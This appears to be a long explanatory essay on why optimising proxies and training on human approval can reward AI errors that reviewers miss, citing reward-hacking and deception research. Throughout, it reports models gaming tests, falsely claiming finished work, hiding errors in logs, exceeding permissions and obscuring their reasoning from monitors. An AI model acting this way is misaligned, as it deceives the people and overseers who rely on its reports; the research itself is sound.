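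The students had probably also seen many of the right answers before. Human-written text contains simple science facts and discussions of most of the tasks, so the supervisor only had to bring out what the student had read. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues began to test this by using an older, weaker image classifier to supervise image models that had learned without labels. The models recovered 58% and 42% of the gap. People had already labelled those images, though, so the experiment tested a different kind of training, not knowledge beyond the human level.

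Burns and colleagues also measured only how accurately students judged fixed examples. They did not use those judgements to train an agent, as developers do with a trained evaluator, and such an agent could exploit the errors in them.

Measuring the performance gap recovered requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to grade the student, and the engineer has none for the payment system. She could instead ask the agent the same questions about older systems whose faults were found only after reviewers had approved them, and count how often it correctly contradicts those reviewers. This works only if the agent's training data didn't describe the faults, and it can't test the agent on faults that nobody has found.

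## Options that open only to a more capable agent

An agent's behaviour can get worse even if the rule it learned never changes. The rule ranks the actions the agent can think of and carry out, and a more capable agent has more of them. When the coding agent could write only small fixes, the engineer could judge any of them. Once the agent can build a payment system, the same rule ranks thousands of designs that no engineer has considered.

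### A longer list to choose from

The numbers in this table are invented. The judged value is the score the agent's rule gives an option, and the real value is how good the option is for the people concerned.

| Option | Judged value | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 9 | 9 |
| E | 12 | −20 |

An agent that can reach only A, B and C chooses B and delivers 8. If it can also reach D, it chooses D and delivers 9. If it can reach E as well, it chooses E, which has the highest score, 12, but delivers −20. Greater ability improves the result at first and then makes it worse, and a developer who had seen only the first two results would expect another improvement.

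The rule scored four of the five options exactly right. Its one error did damage because it ranked E first. A score of 8.5 for E would still have been a huge overestimate, but an agent that could reach D would never have chosen E. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring option will choose any option whose score is overestimated enough to rank first, and a longer list can contain more overestimates that large.

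Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, describes designs that behave well only while they are weak in Arbital's *Context disaster*. Let U be the goal the agent pursues, V what people truly value, and 0 the value of never running the agent. Π₁ is the narrow set of policies open to a weak agent, and Π₂ is the wider set open to a stronger one. The problem arises when

V(best policy for U in Π₁) > 0 and V(best policy for U in Π₂) < 0

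where both values are expectations. Yudkowsky's example is an early proposal to teach an AI its goal by showing it pictures of smiling people. A weak system can make its users smile only by doing its tasks well. A stronger one could give them heroin, or cover whole galaxies with tiny smiley faces.

He compares early tests to drawing from one barrel to learn about another. The draws are informative if the barrels are alike, but no statistical guarantee carries over. He separates this problem from that of an agent that foresees people would object to its plans and behaves well until they can't stop it. The agent in the table doesn't need that foresight.

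### Goodhart's law at the extremes

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. In the simplest, called regressional, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so the highest-scoring options owe part of their score to luck. These options are worse than their scores suggest, but still better than average.

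The table illustrates the extremal form, in which optimisation reaches a region where the measure no longer relates to the goal as it did before. Sometimes the old relation was only an approximation that fitted ordinary cases, as a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve. In other cases the relation itself changes beyond some point a, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as

G = M + x if M ≤ a

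G = M + y if M > a

In the table, x is 0, a lies between 9 and 12, and y is −32. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings don't predict damage the way its lower ones do. A load test can mislead similarly. If the test machine can send at most 1,000 payments a second, a clean result is little evidence of how the system handles 5,000.

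*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the extremal form of Goodhart's law is harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether pushing a measure further is merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that very large gaps are not vanishingly rare. Developers would therefore want to know how large the rarest errors are, and ordinary cases are a poor guide to that.

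### When the proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions, optimising a proxy must eventually do harm. In its model, people value L attributes of the world, but the agent's proxy includes only J < L of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system's proxy objective counts only revenue and engagement.

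Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16, and that none can fall below zero. (These starting values are invented.) Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement can raise the total to 20, with all four at 5. The proxy is then 10, but it can still rise to about 14.1 if diversity and well-being fall to zero. An agent that keeps optimising the proxy ends there, where the total is also about 14.1, less than at the start.

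The loss in this example is limited because no attribute can go below zero. The theorem concerns lower floors. For any level of utility, however bad, there is a floor low enough that complete optimisation of the proxy ends at or below that level. This holds whichever attributes the proxy counts, on these assumptions:

- The proxy never changes and always omits at least one attribute.
- The agent pushes the proxy as high as resources allow.
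- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

The proof relies heavily on competition for resources, since an agent has no reason to reduce an attribute if doing so gains it nothing. Speed and duplicate checking do compete in the payment system, because each payment has to wait while the system checks for a duplicate. A proxy that counts speed but not double charges therefore rewards dropping the check. Complete optimisation is less realistic, because developers stop training at some point and restrict what agents may do.

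Even a small error in a proxy can cause failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy slightly rewards an instrumental goal, something valuable only as a step towards the real goal. The agent that maximises its average reward then never moves past that step.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to make a fixed reward safe for a very capable agent. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes. An agent acting at random achieves little, good or bad, much as an untrained robot just falls over. An agent that competently pursues an arbitrary goal could be far worse. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between these two levels, and prove that a reward that keeps the agent above it must carry at least

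D / p

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one given outcome, and D grows with the distance between the threshold and the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply a million times D.

In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Protective shutdowns cause most of the outages, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger these shutdowns. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

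The proof assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about the next. People's values aren't independent in this way. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the amount of feedback required would still be enormous, but show this only for a special case in which an agent can reach either all of a group's outcomes or none. The theorem explains how competence could lead to catastrophe, but it gives a poor estimate of how much feedback a coding agent needs.

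Their more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is that even a proxy that carries very little information can lead to better results than random action if the agent optimises it only weakly. In the table, this weak optimiser corresponds to the agent that can reach D but not E.

### Blocking one bad option at a time

A developer who discovered E could forbid it, but Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, also by Yudkowsky, explains why this may not help for long. If developers penalise the agent's top-ranked option, X, its next best option may be X′, the closest option to X that escapes the penalty. Forbidding E achieves little if the agent can also reach an E′ with a judged value of 11.9 and a real value of −19.

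Yudkowsky imagines an agent whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. Then it learns about heroin, and its developers add a penalty for giving people heroin. As they patch each workaround, it turns to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on any list, then to paying people to administer heroin, then to advertising it. After the last patch, it goes back to helping with the rubbish, and its behavior seems fine until it becomes capable enough to alter people's brains directly.

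He expects this pattern under three conditions. The agent must search for whatever achieves its goal, so that when one route is blocked it turns to a similar one. The domain must have too many similar routes for anyone to list, unlike noughts and crosses. And the developers must be unable to give the agent an exact standard of success, unlike in chess, where checkmate provides one. People sometimes do the same when a new law closes a profitable scheme and they switch to one that just satisfies the law's wording.

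In a comment on the article, "Paul", evidently the Paul Christiano who later worked on latent knowledge, largely agrees with the argument but concludes that reasonable people won't build a system to maximise something while avoiding a list of bad solutions, because it is so plainly doomed. The reply is that agents trained on approval would probably end up maximising too. Coding agents that rewrite a program until its tests pass are at least close to this.

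### Experiments with more capable agents

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study of how an agent's ability affects its exploitation of a flawed reward. Pan and colleagues devised nine proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, Covid policy and blood-glucose control, and for the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured a "true" reward that the agents never received. They varied ability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

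For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks got larger, and in four of those it fell suddenly. The clearest case was a motorway junction where the goal was short commutes and the proxy was high average speed. Small networks let their car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the average commute got longer because the passengers on the slip road were stuck.

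In the Covid simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions before signs of infection were visible. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy did not account for the political damage of restricting people without an obvious reason. The glucose result is more debatable. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the total cost rose. This is a failure only for a patient who prefers the cheaper treatment, which is the case Pan and colleagues had in mind.

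In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, although some agents found a bug that let the plane sit still. The other proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying, and the true reward at first moved with it but fell as training went on.

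Two findings by Pan and colleagues suggest that developers may get little warning when optimising a proxy reward does harm. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most settings, including some where optimising the proxy did harm. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a smaller, trusted one, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

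The networks were small, though, and the researchers chose the proxies. They also trained each network separately, keeping only the reward the same, so a larger network did not simply keep a smaller one's rule and gain new options.

Later studies of language models do not show a simple upward trend. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming tasks, more capable Anthropic reasoning models cheated less. By contrast, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that directly optimising the observed reward reliably raised that reward but did not improve, and sometimes worsened, a hidden measure of safety.

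The study most similar to the payment system is *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Coding agents had to write 30 programs, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, one visible test might join tables and another group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

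All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden ones, but even they had some gap between the two pass rates. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs instead of compiling them. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, although some of it is probably inability to make the features work together.

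*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) may help to reconcile these trends. It found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A more capable agent can more easily find an honest solution to any given task, but people also assign it harder tasks. A better coding agent is less likely to cheat on the invoice fix, but people are also more likely to give it the payment system. The main remaining uncertainty, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), is whether models would exploit their rewards under natural conditions, and not just in tests designed to tempt them.

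### Fixed norms and changing norms

Norms don't necessarily avoid these problems. An agent that complies with a norm has nothing left to maximise in that norm, but it still has a job to do, and the best way to do it may be something the norms only just permit. Suppose a project requires every failed payment to appear in a report. An agent trying to report fewer failures could label them "deferred". If the project then requires a report of deferred payments, the agent can choose another label.

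Rohin Shah, who proposed that AI systems learn norms, told a reader it was too early to say how pessimistic he was about nearest unblocked strategies. He thought they were very likely if the norms were hardcoded and never updated. Letting the norms evolve might be fine, he said, but they would have to change as fast as the world did.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a similar remedy, in which people regularly give the agent a new proxy. If the proxy counts the attributes that currently matter most, and the agent never sacrifices one attribute without gaining in another, small gains in the proxy are real gains. This guarantee holds only near the current state of the world, and only if people can see that state and know what matters in it. An agent that writes 60,000 lines overnight could go well beyond that range before the engineers next discuss their norms.

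Their other remedy is for the agent to leave every omitted attribute as it was. Gains in the proxy are then real gains too, but the agent would have to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Yudkowsky suggests approving categories of action in advance, instead of allowing everything that nobody has forbidden. This is safer, but it also rules out good options that nobody has approved.

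### A plan that is legal and strange

In *Beyond the human training distribution*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive trained to raise its company's share price. It avoids crude tricks such as hacking the stock ticker, and instead plans and brings about the following events. The company makes semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as companions and assistants, and gives prototypes to shareholders at the annual meeting. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good, leaving the shareholders with the only such teddies in existence. The teddies bring their owners prestige, listen supportively, and run their social media accounts so well that the owners become more popular.

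Armstrong considers the plan manipulative but not illegal. He feels he needs more information before judging it, and he expects readers to feel the same. The plan also raises a difficulty for Shah's hope. The norms changed quickly in this story, and the plan relied on that change because the ban made the teddies rare. An agent that can predict how a community will react can build the reaction into its plans.

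The plan departs from the original goal in two ways. The share price falls to zero, but the shareholders gain something else, and people could at least try to compare the loss with the gain. Judging whether creating the teddies is wrong is harder. People would have to reason from what they think about pets, servants or the use of human tissue, and their verdict might depend on which comparison they thought of first. Armstrong calls such values "under- (but not un-)defined", because people can still rule out some answers. For instance, they rarely conclude that hacking the stock ticker is moral.

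Armstrong has since named the skill of extending values to new situations "value generalisation", and he argues that alignment requires it. *Value generalisation theory of change* treats Goodhart's law as a failure of this skill, since a proxy that worked in one environment stops working in another. Armstrong also argues there that optimisation pushes an agent towards situations where people's values are poorly defined, because that is where a high score is most likely to come without a good result. In the sequel, *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), he proposes a small research team to work on the skill directly. Testing the skill will be difficult, because people can't check a value against what happens as they can a forecast.

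### Where people have no settled preference

An agent that lets a shop charge its customers twice clearly goes against the customers' preferences, but people may not yet have any preference about the teddies that an agent could go against.

One response is to ask what people would choose after learning the facts and thinking them over. Yudkowsky's formula relies on something like this, since it takes V to be either an idealised, consistent version of people's values or a pretence that their desires are coherent. This approach can give an answer even where nobody has yet formed a view, but somebody has to decide how to inform people. Armstrong points out that a list of the future positions of atoms would be accurate but useless, so people need a summary, and choosing what goes into it is a value judgement. One such choice is whether to include the suffering of insects. It is just as hard to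 define an uncoerced answer. People would want an AI to tell them "do this or your child dies" if that were true, but not if the AI had arranged the danger. These problems would matter little if every fair summary led to the same verdict, but in the case of the teddies, the verdict might depend on the summary.

Another response is to judge an agent by the procedures people use to settle new norms, such as the negotiated standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour. An agent then diverges if it acts against the procedure's outcome, or does something irreversible before there is one. On this view the AI chief executive was clearly at fault, because it created the teddies before anyone had decided whether to allow them. But a procedure can go wrong, as when a standards committee approves a payment design without noticing the double charge, and the agent might also influence the procedure.

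In some cases there may also be no fact about what people prefer, but that would not make every choice acceptable. Suppose two ways of extending people's values are equally faithful to their current values. The teddies are worth 4 under the first and −6 under the second. Under both, doing nothing is worth 0 and hacking the stock ticker is worth −10. An agent that hacks the ticker therefore diverges from people's preferences under both extensions. If it makes the teddies instead, it diverges only under the second, and no further fact determines which extension is correct.

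This last view seems the most accurate for the teddies, but it leaves a capable agent too much freedom. The agent can choose which unsettled questions come up, and its actions can change the answers. After a year with a supportive teddy, an owner may well approve of the plan, but that would be weak evidence that the plan was right, since the teddy helped produce the approval. A sensible precaution from the procedural view is to wait for a decision before doing anything irreversible.

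The coding agent's design could also raise a question that people haven't settled. Its payment system might give faster refunds to customers it predicts will stay loyal, which could be legal and good for the shop but might strike people as unfair. The engineer could understand every line of that design and still not know whether to approve it. More time would help her find the double charge, but to decide about the refunds she would need the client and the customers to work out what they want.

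## How training on approval favours errors that reviewers miss

The engineer decides which patches go live, and her decisions also train the agent. If she misses the double charge in the payment system, the agent gets the same reward as it would for a sound design. Training therefore makes the kinds of error she catches rarer but can make the kinds she misses more common, even if nobody intends this and the agent has no plan to fool her.

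### A thousand outputs

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. An agent produces 1,000 outputs before training and 1,000 after, and its reviewers are equally strict both times.

| Output | Approval rate | Number before | Approved before | Number after | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 600 | 570 | 600 | 570 |
| Plainly wrong | 5% | 320 | 16 | 40 | 2 |
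| Subtly wrong | 90% | 80 | 72 | 360 | 324 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 658 | 1,000 | 896 |

Training raises approval from 65.8% to 89.6%, while accuracy stays at 60%. Reviewers approved 88 of the 400 wrong outputs (22%) before training and 326 (81.5%) afterwards. The client, who receives only approved work, is worse off because the share of that work that is wrong rises from about 13% to 36%.

The mix could change like this if 400 of the tasks are too hard for the agent. It always gets these wrong, but its errors can be plain or subtle, and a subtle error is 18 times as likely to be approved. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by a factor proportional to its approval rate. On the hard tasks, the ratio of subtle to plain errors then rises from 1:4 to 4.5:1 after one round and 81:1 after two. The 9:1 ratio in the table is between the ratios after one and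 two rounds.

On tasks the agent can do, training on approval favours correct answers strongly over obvious errors, which is why it works so well at first. It favours them only slightly over subtle errors, because reviewers approve 95% of correct answers and 90% of subtle errors. Each round of training therefore raises the odds of a correct answer against a subtle error by less than 6%, which may not be enough if correct answers take more work to find.

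A developer can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the agent is getting better at the tasks or at hiding its failures. A developer who assumed that four fifths of the agent's errors were still plain would infer from 89.6% approval that the agent was now right about 93% of the time.

### When the evaluator sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a formal version of the problem for evaluators who see only part of what happened. The agent produces a full history s, which is worth G(s) to the evaluator. She sees only an observation of it, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which histories could have produced that log. Her estimate, G_obs(s), is the average value of those histories, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Shown the logs of two histories, s and s′, she prefers the first with probability

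P = σ(β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)))

where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β measures how consistently she picks the log she rates higher. This model is generous to her, because apart from random slips her only handicap is missing information.

Standard training treats her choices as if she had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, and if each history always produces the same log, it recovers G_obs instead of G (up to a constant). The agent then learns to maximise J_obs, the average of G_obs over its behaviour, when the evaluator would want it to maximise J, the average of G. For each history, Lang and colleagues define how far she overestimates or underestimates its value:

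E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

A policy shows "deceptive inflation" relative to another if its average E⁺ is higher and it looks better to the evaluator (its J_obs is higher). It shows "overjustification" if its average E⁻ is lower but its true value J is lower too, so that it loses too much true value in making a good impression. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that is best for J_obs but not for J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to a policy that is best for J but not for J_obs.

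For any policy, J_obs equals J plus the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻. The policy that training favours has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so it must have a higher average E⁺, a lower average E⁻ or both. The subtly wrong outputs in the table are those with a large E⁺.

In one published example, an agent has to install two pieces of software and can add a command that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or the installation failed silently. Suppose, with invented values, that success is worth 6, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and a skipped installation 0, and that half of all attempts fail. Honest logging is then worth 1 on average, and hiding errors is worth 0.5. If the evaluator thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability p, she values that log at −5p,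 and hiding errors seems to her to be worth 3 − 2.5p on average. She therefore rates hiding errors above honest logging whenever p is below 0.8, even though honest logging is worth more.

General suspicion causes a different problem, called overjustification. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message in the log by default. If the evaluator assumes that no message means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to produce long logs that she would rather not read. When Lang and colleagues simulated both examples, the agent's behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted.

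The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, because she would then discount logs that show no errors by the right amount. More realistically, developers could try to model what she believes when she sees each log, and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where standard training had failed. It produced the best policy in three of them, once by luck. In the hidden-error example, developers can't fully infer her values from her choices even if they know her beliefs exactly, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have discarded any errors. The correction would be even harder in the payment system, because the engineer has no particular belief about a fault she has never thought of.

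### An experiment with human reviewers, and a challenge to it

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens to real people, using two tasks. In the first, drawn from the QuALITY dataset, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, drawn from the APPS dataset, a model wrote a program to solve a hard problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

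The models were trained on substitutes for human judgement. For the reading task, one reward model predicted people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another predicted general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
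|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three. The share of wrong answers that reviewers approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which the paper's abstract writes as percentages. Both are relative increases of about 60%. The figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they correspond to the 400 hard tasks in the invented example.

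The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after the model was trained than before. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so people relied on tests. Some of these programs passed all the tests the evaluators wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. On the reading task, the model became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

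*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presents its finding as the result of a standard training pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disagree in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). On the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for being convincing but had no way to check whether it was correct. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which in more than 85% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question, so it had little to learn except persuasion. On the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

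They then corrected the experiment that used general chatbot preferences by giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer model and having it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy to over 70%, and the original pattern, in which reward rose as accuracy fell, disappeared. When they shortened the passages again while keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but the pattern did not return, so the missing text cannot have been the only cause. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment. They also accept the general argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

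The original team replied that the flawed supervision was deliberate, since a person with a few minutes can't check a long passage either. That is true of many real reviews, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model as well. A competent agent can often find the right answer even when its reviewer can't recognise it. Neither version of the experiment gave the agent the full passage and the judge none of it, although that setup is the most like the payment system.

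The experiment still shows that people can become worse at spotting a model's errors after it trains on a reward that doesn't depend on whether its answers are true. The programming result is stronger, because the reward there was at least related to correctness and nobody has shown that the effect disappears when the bugs are fixed. The experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary training on approval has this effect, or any estimate of the effect's size in commercial models.

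### Overselling in work that is hard to check

Evidence from deployed models is less controlled. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reports that, in his experience, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program can't easily check. His impression was that AI systems were improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good.

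The details fit the mechanism fairly well. Opus 4.5 tended to skip the hardest parts of a task, where it was most likely to fail visibly. It would then write a long list of what it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and either omit the skipped parts or mention them where a reader would hardly notice. Greenblatt guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded it for skipping work that might have exposed a clear failure.

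He also used separate copies of the model as reviewers. This helped, but a persuasive write-up sometimes fooled a reviewer even when its instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for. The reviewers' scores could also be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, partly because runs in which the model cheated achieved less but looked better. A developer who rewarded the highest-scoring runs would train the next model to cheat in the same way.

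Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He doesn't think it reflects a coherent hidden goal or intentional sabotage, and he hadn't seen the models tell direct, obviously deliberate lies. In April 2026 he estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks as hard to check as his own were at the time. But he thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

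These observations come from one person, who says that his way of using the models makes such problems more common and easier to see. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays a similar case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user asked Anthropic's coding agent to go through 80 files. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full write-up, but it had opened only 11.

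### Undetected errors in safety research

Overselling is most worrying where nobody discovers the truth in time. Bowkis and colleagues apply the argument to a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. This research includes many of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much a laboratory test of an agent's honesty reveals about its honesty in use.

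If developers train agents on human verdicts about such tasks, the agents learn the flaws in those verdicts, and human review is likely to miss the same errors. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons this could be worse than with human researchers. Training optimises agents' work for approval more strongly than a career optimises a human researcher's. Agents can make mistakes that no human would make and no reviewer thinks to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. They also produce more work, which leaves reviewers less time for each piece.

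Errors can also enter when people combine results that are individually sound. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being mistaken. The chance that all ten are mistaken is one in ten billion if their mistakes are independent, but about 10% if they all rest on the same assumption and it has a 10% chance of being false. Agents that share a network and a training history are likely to share assumptions, so ten of their studies may provide little more evidence than one.

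Other sciences also make lasting errors, but they usually correct them by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, and physicists abandoned it only after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because researchers may discover that an assessment was overconfident only by releasing a dangerous system. They conclude that agents would have to do such tasks well the first time. This would require either good behaviour that carries over from easier tasks or methods that improve human judgement, such as debate and decomposition.

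The argument concerns what could happen and includes no estimate of how often it would. It is strongest where reviewers tend to err in the same direction and no later event exposes their errors. Payment systems are a less extreme case because a customer who is charged twice will probably complain, but by then the agent has received its reward.

### Impossible tasks

Bowkis and colleagues also cite two measurements from coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are useful because testers know that every reported success is false without having to judge the work. They show what an agent does when it cannot produce a correct answer, as on the 400 hard tasks out of the 1,000.

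The rates vary widely with the model and the instructions. According to *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, telling Opus 4.7 not to cheat reduced its rate from 45% to 12.5%. Opus 4.6 also started at 45%, but the same instruction reduced its rate only to 37.5%. The published rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 attempts, so small differences between models may be due to chance. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* attributes the 29% figure to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and reports that the previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 7%.

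Later models have mostly done better on related measures, with exceptions:

- Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.
- Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often agrees to assert something it knows to be false if it judges the harm to be low.
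- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went the other way. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured its highest cheating rate yet for a public model. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted the cheating.
- In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target on difficult or impossible tasks 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. This measures whether a model stays within its permissions, not whether it reports its work honestly, though OpenAI also found that Astra made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities.

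Rates are much lower in ordinary use than on impossible tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one in 400 real coding tasks by OpenAI staff. One of OpenAI's examples was making up research results. This rate, too, includes only what the monitoring caught.

### Two ways for a measured rate to fall

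In the invented example, plain errors fell from 320 to 40 while accuracy stayed the same. A developer who counted only plain errors would have reported an eightfold improvement. The falling rates of false claims could come from models being more honest or from their false claims being harder to detect, and a reader can't tell which from the rates alone.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* makes a similar criticism of GPT-6 Astra. It argues that the pattern of Astra's failures suggests OpenAI had trained away particular behaviours one at a time without fixing their causes, and notes that Apollo Research still caught the model falsifying data labels in 0.17% of runs of a simulated research task. Such a low rate is not strong evidence of a hidden problem, but the general point holds. OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not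 establish that the model is reliable across settings.

In at least one documented case, training reduced the visible part of a problem and increased the rest. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported that a penalty accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning had cut the shortcuts it discussed openly by 61%, while the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Written reasoning is one of the few places where a reviewer might learn of a fault that doesn't show in the finished work. In tests that told the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

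Even so, a lower rate of false success claims on impossible tasks is real progress on those tasks, unless the model has learned to recognise the test. Any claim of success on an impossible task is false, so presenting it well does little to hide the error. It is much less certain that the progress extends to a payment system with a fault nobody has found.

### Limited ability and flawed graders

Some overselling may come from limited ability. An agent that loses track of a long job can report it finished by mistake. Greenblatt accepts that in many of his examples it isn't clear how much of the overselling comes from a lack of ability. But when he asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it had not. The model evidently had access to this information, although the question may have prompted it to check something it had not considered.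 The instruction that reduced Opus 4.7's cheating also suggests that the model could often avoid cheating when given a reason to.

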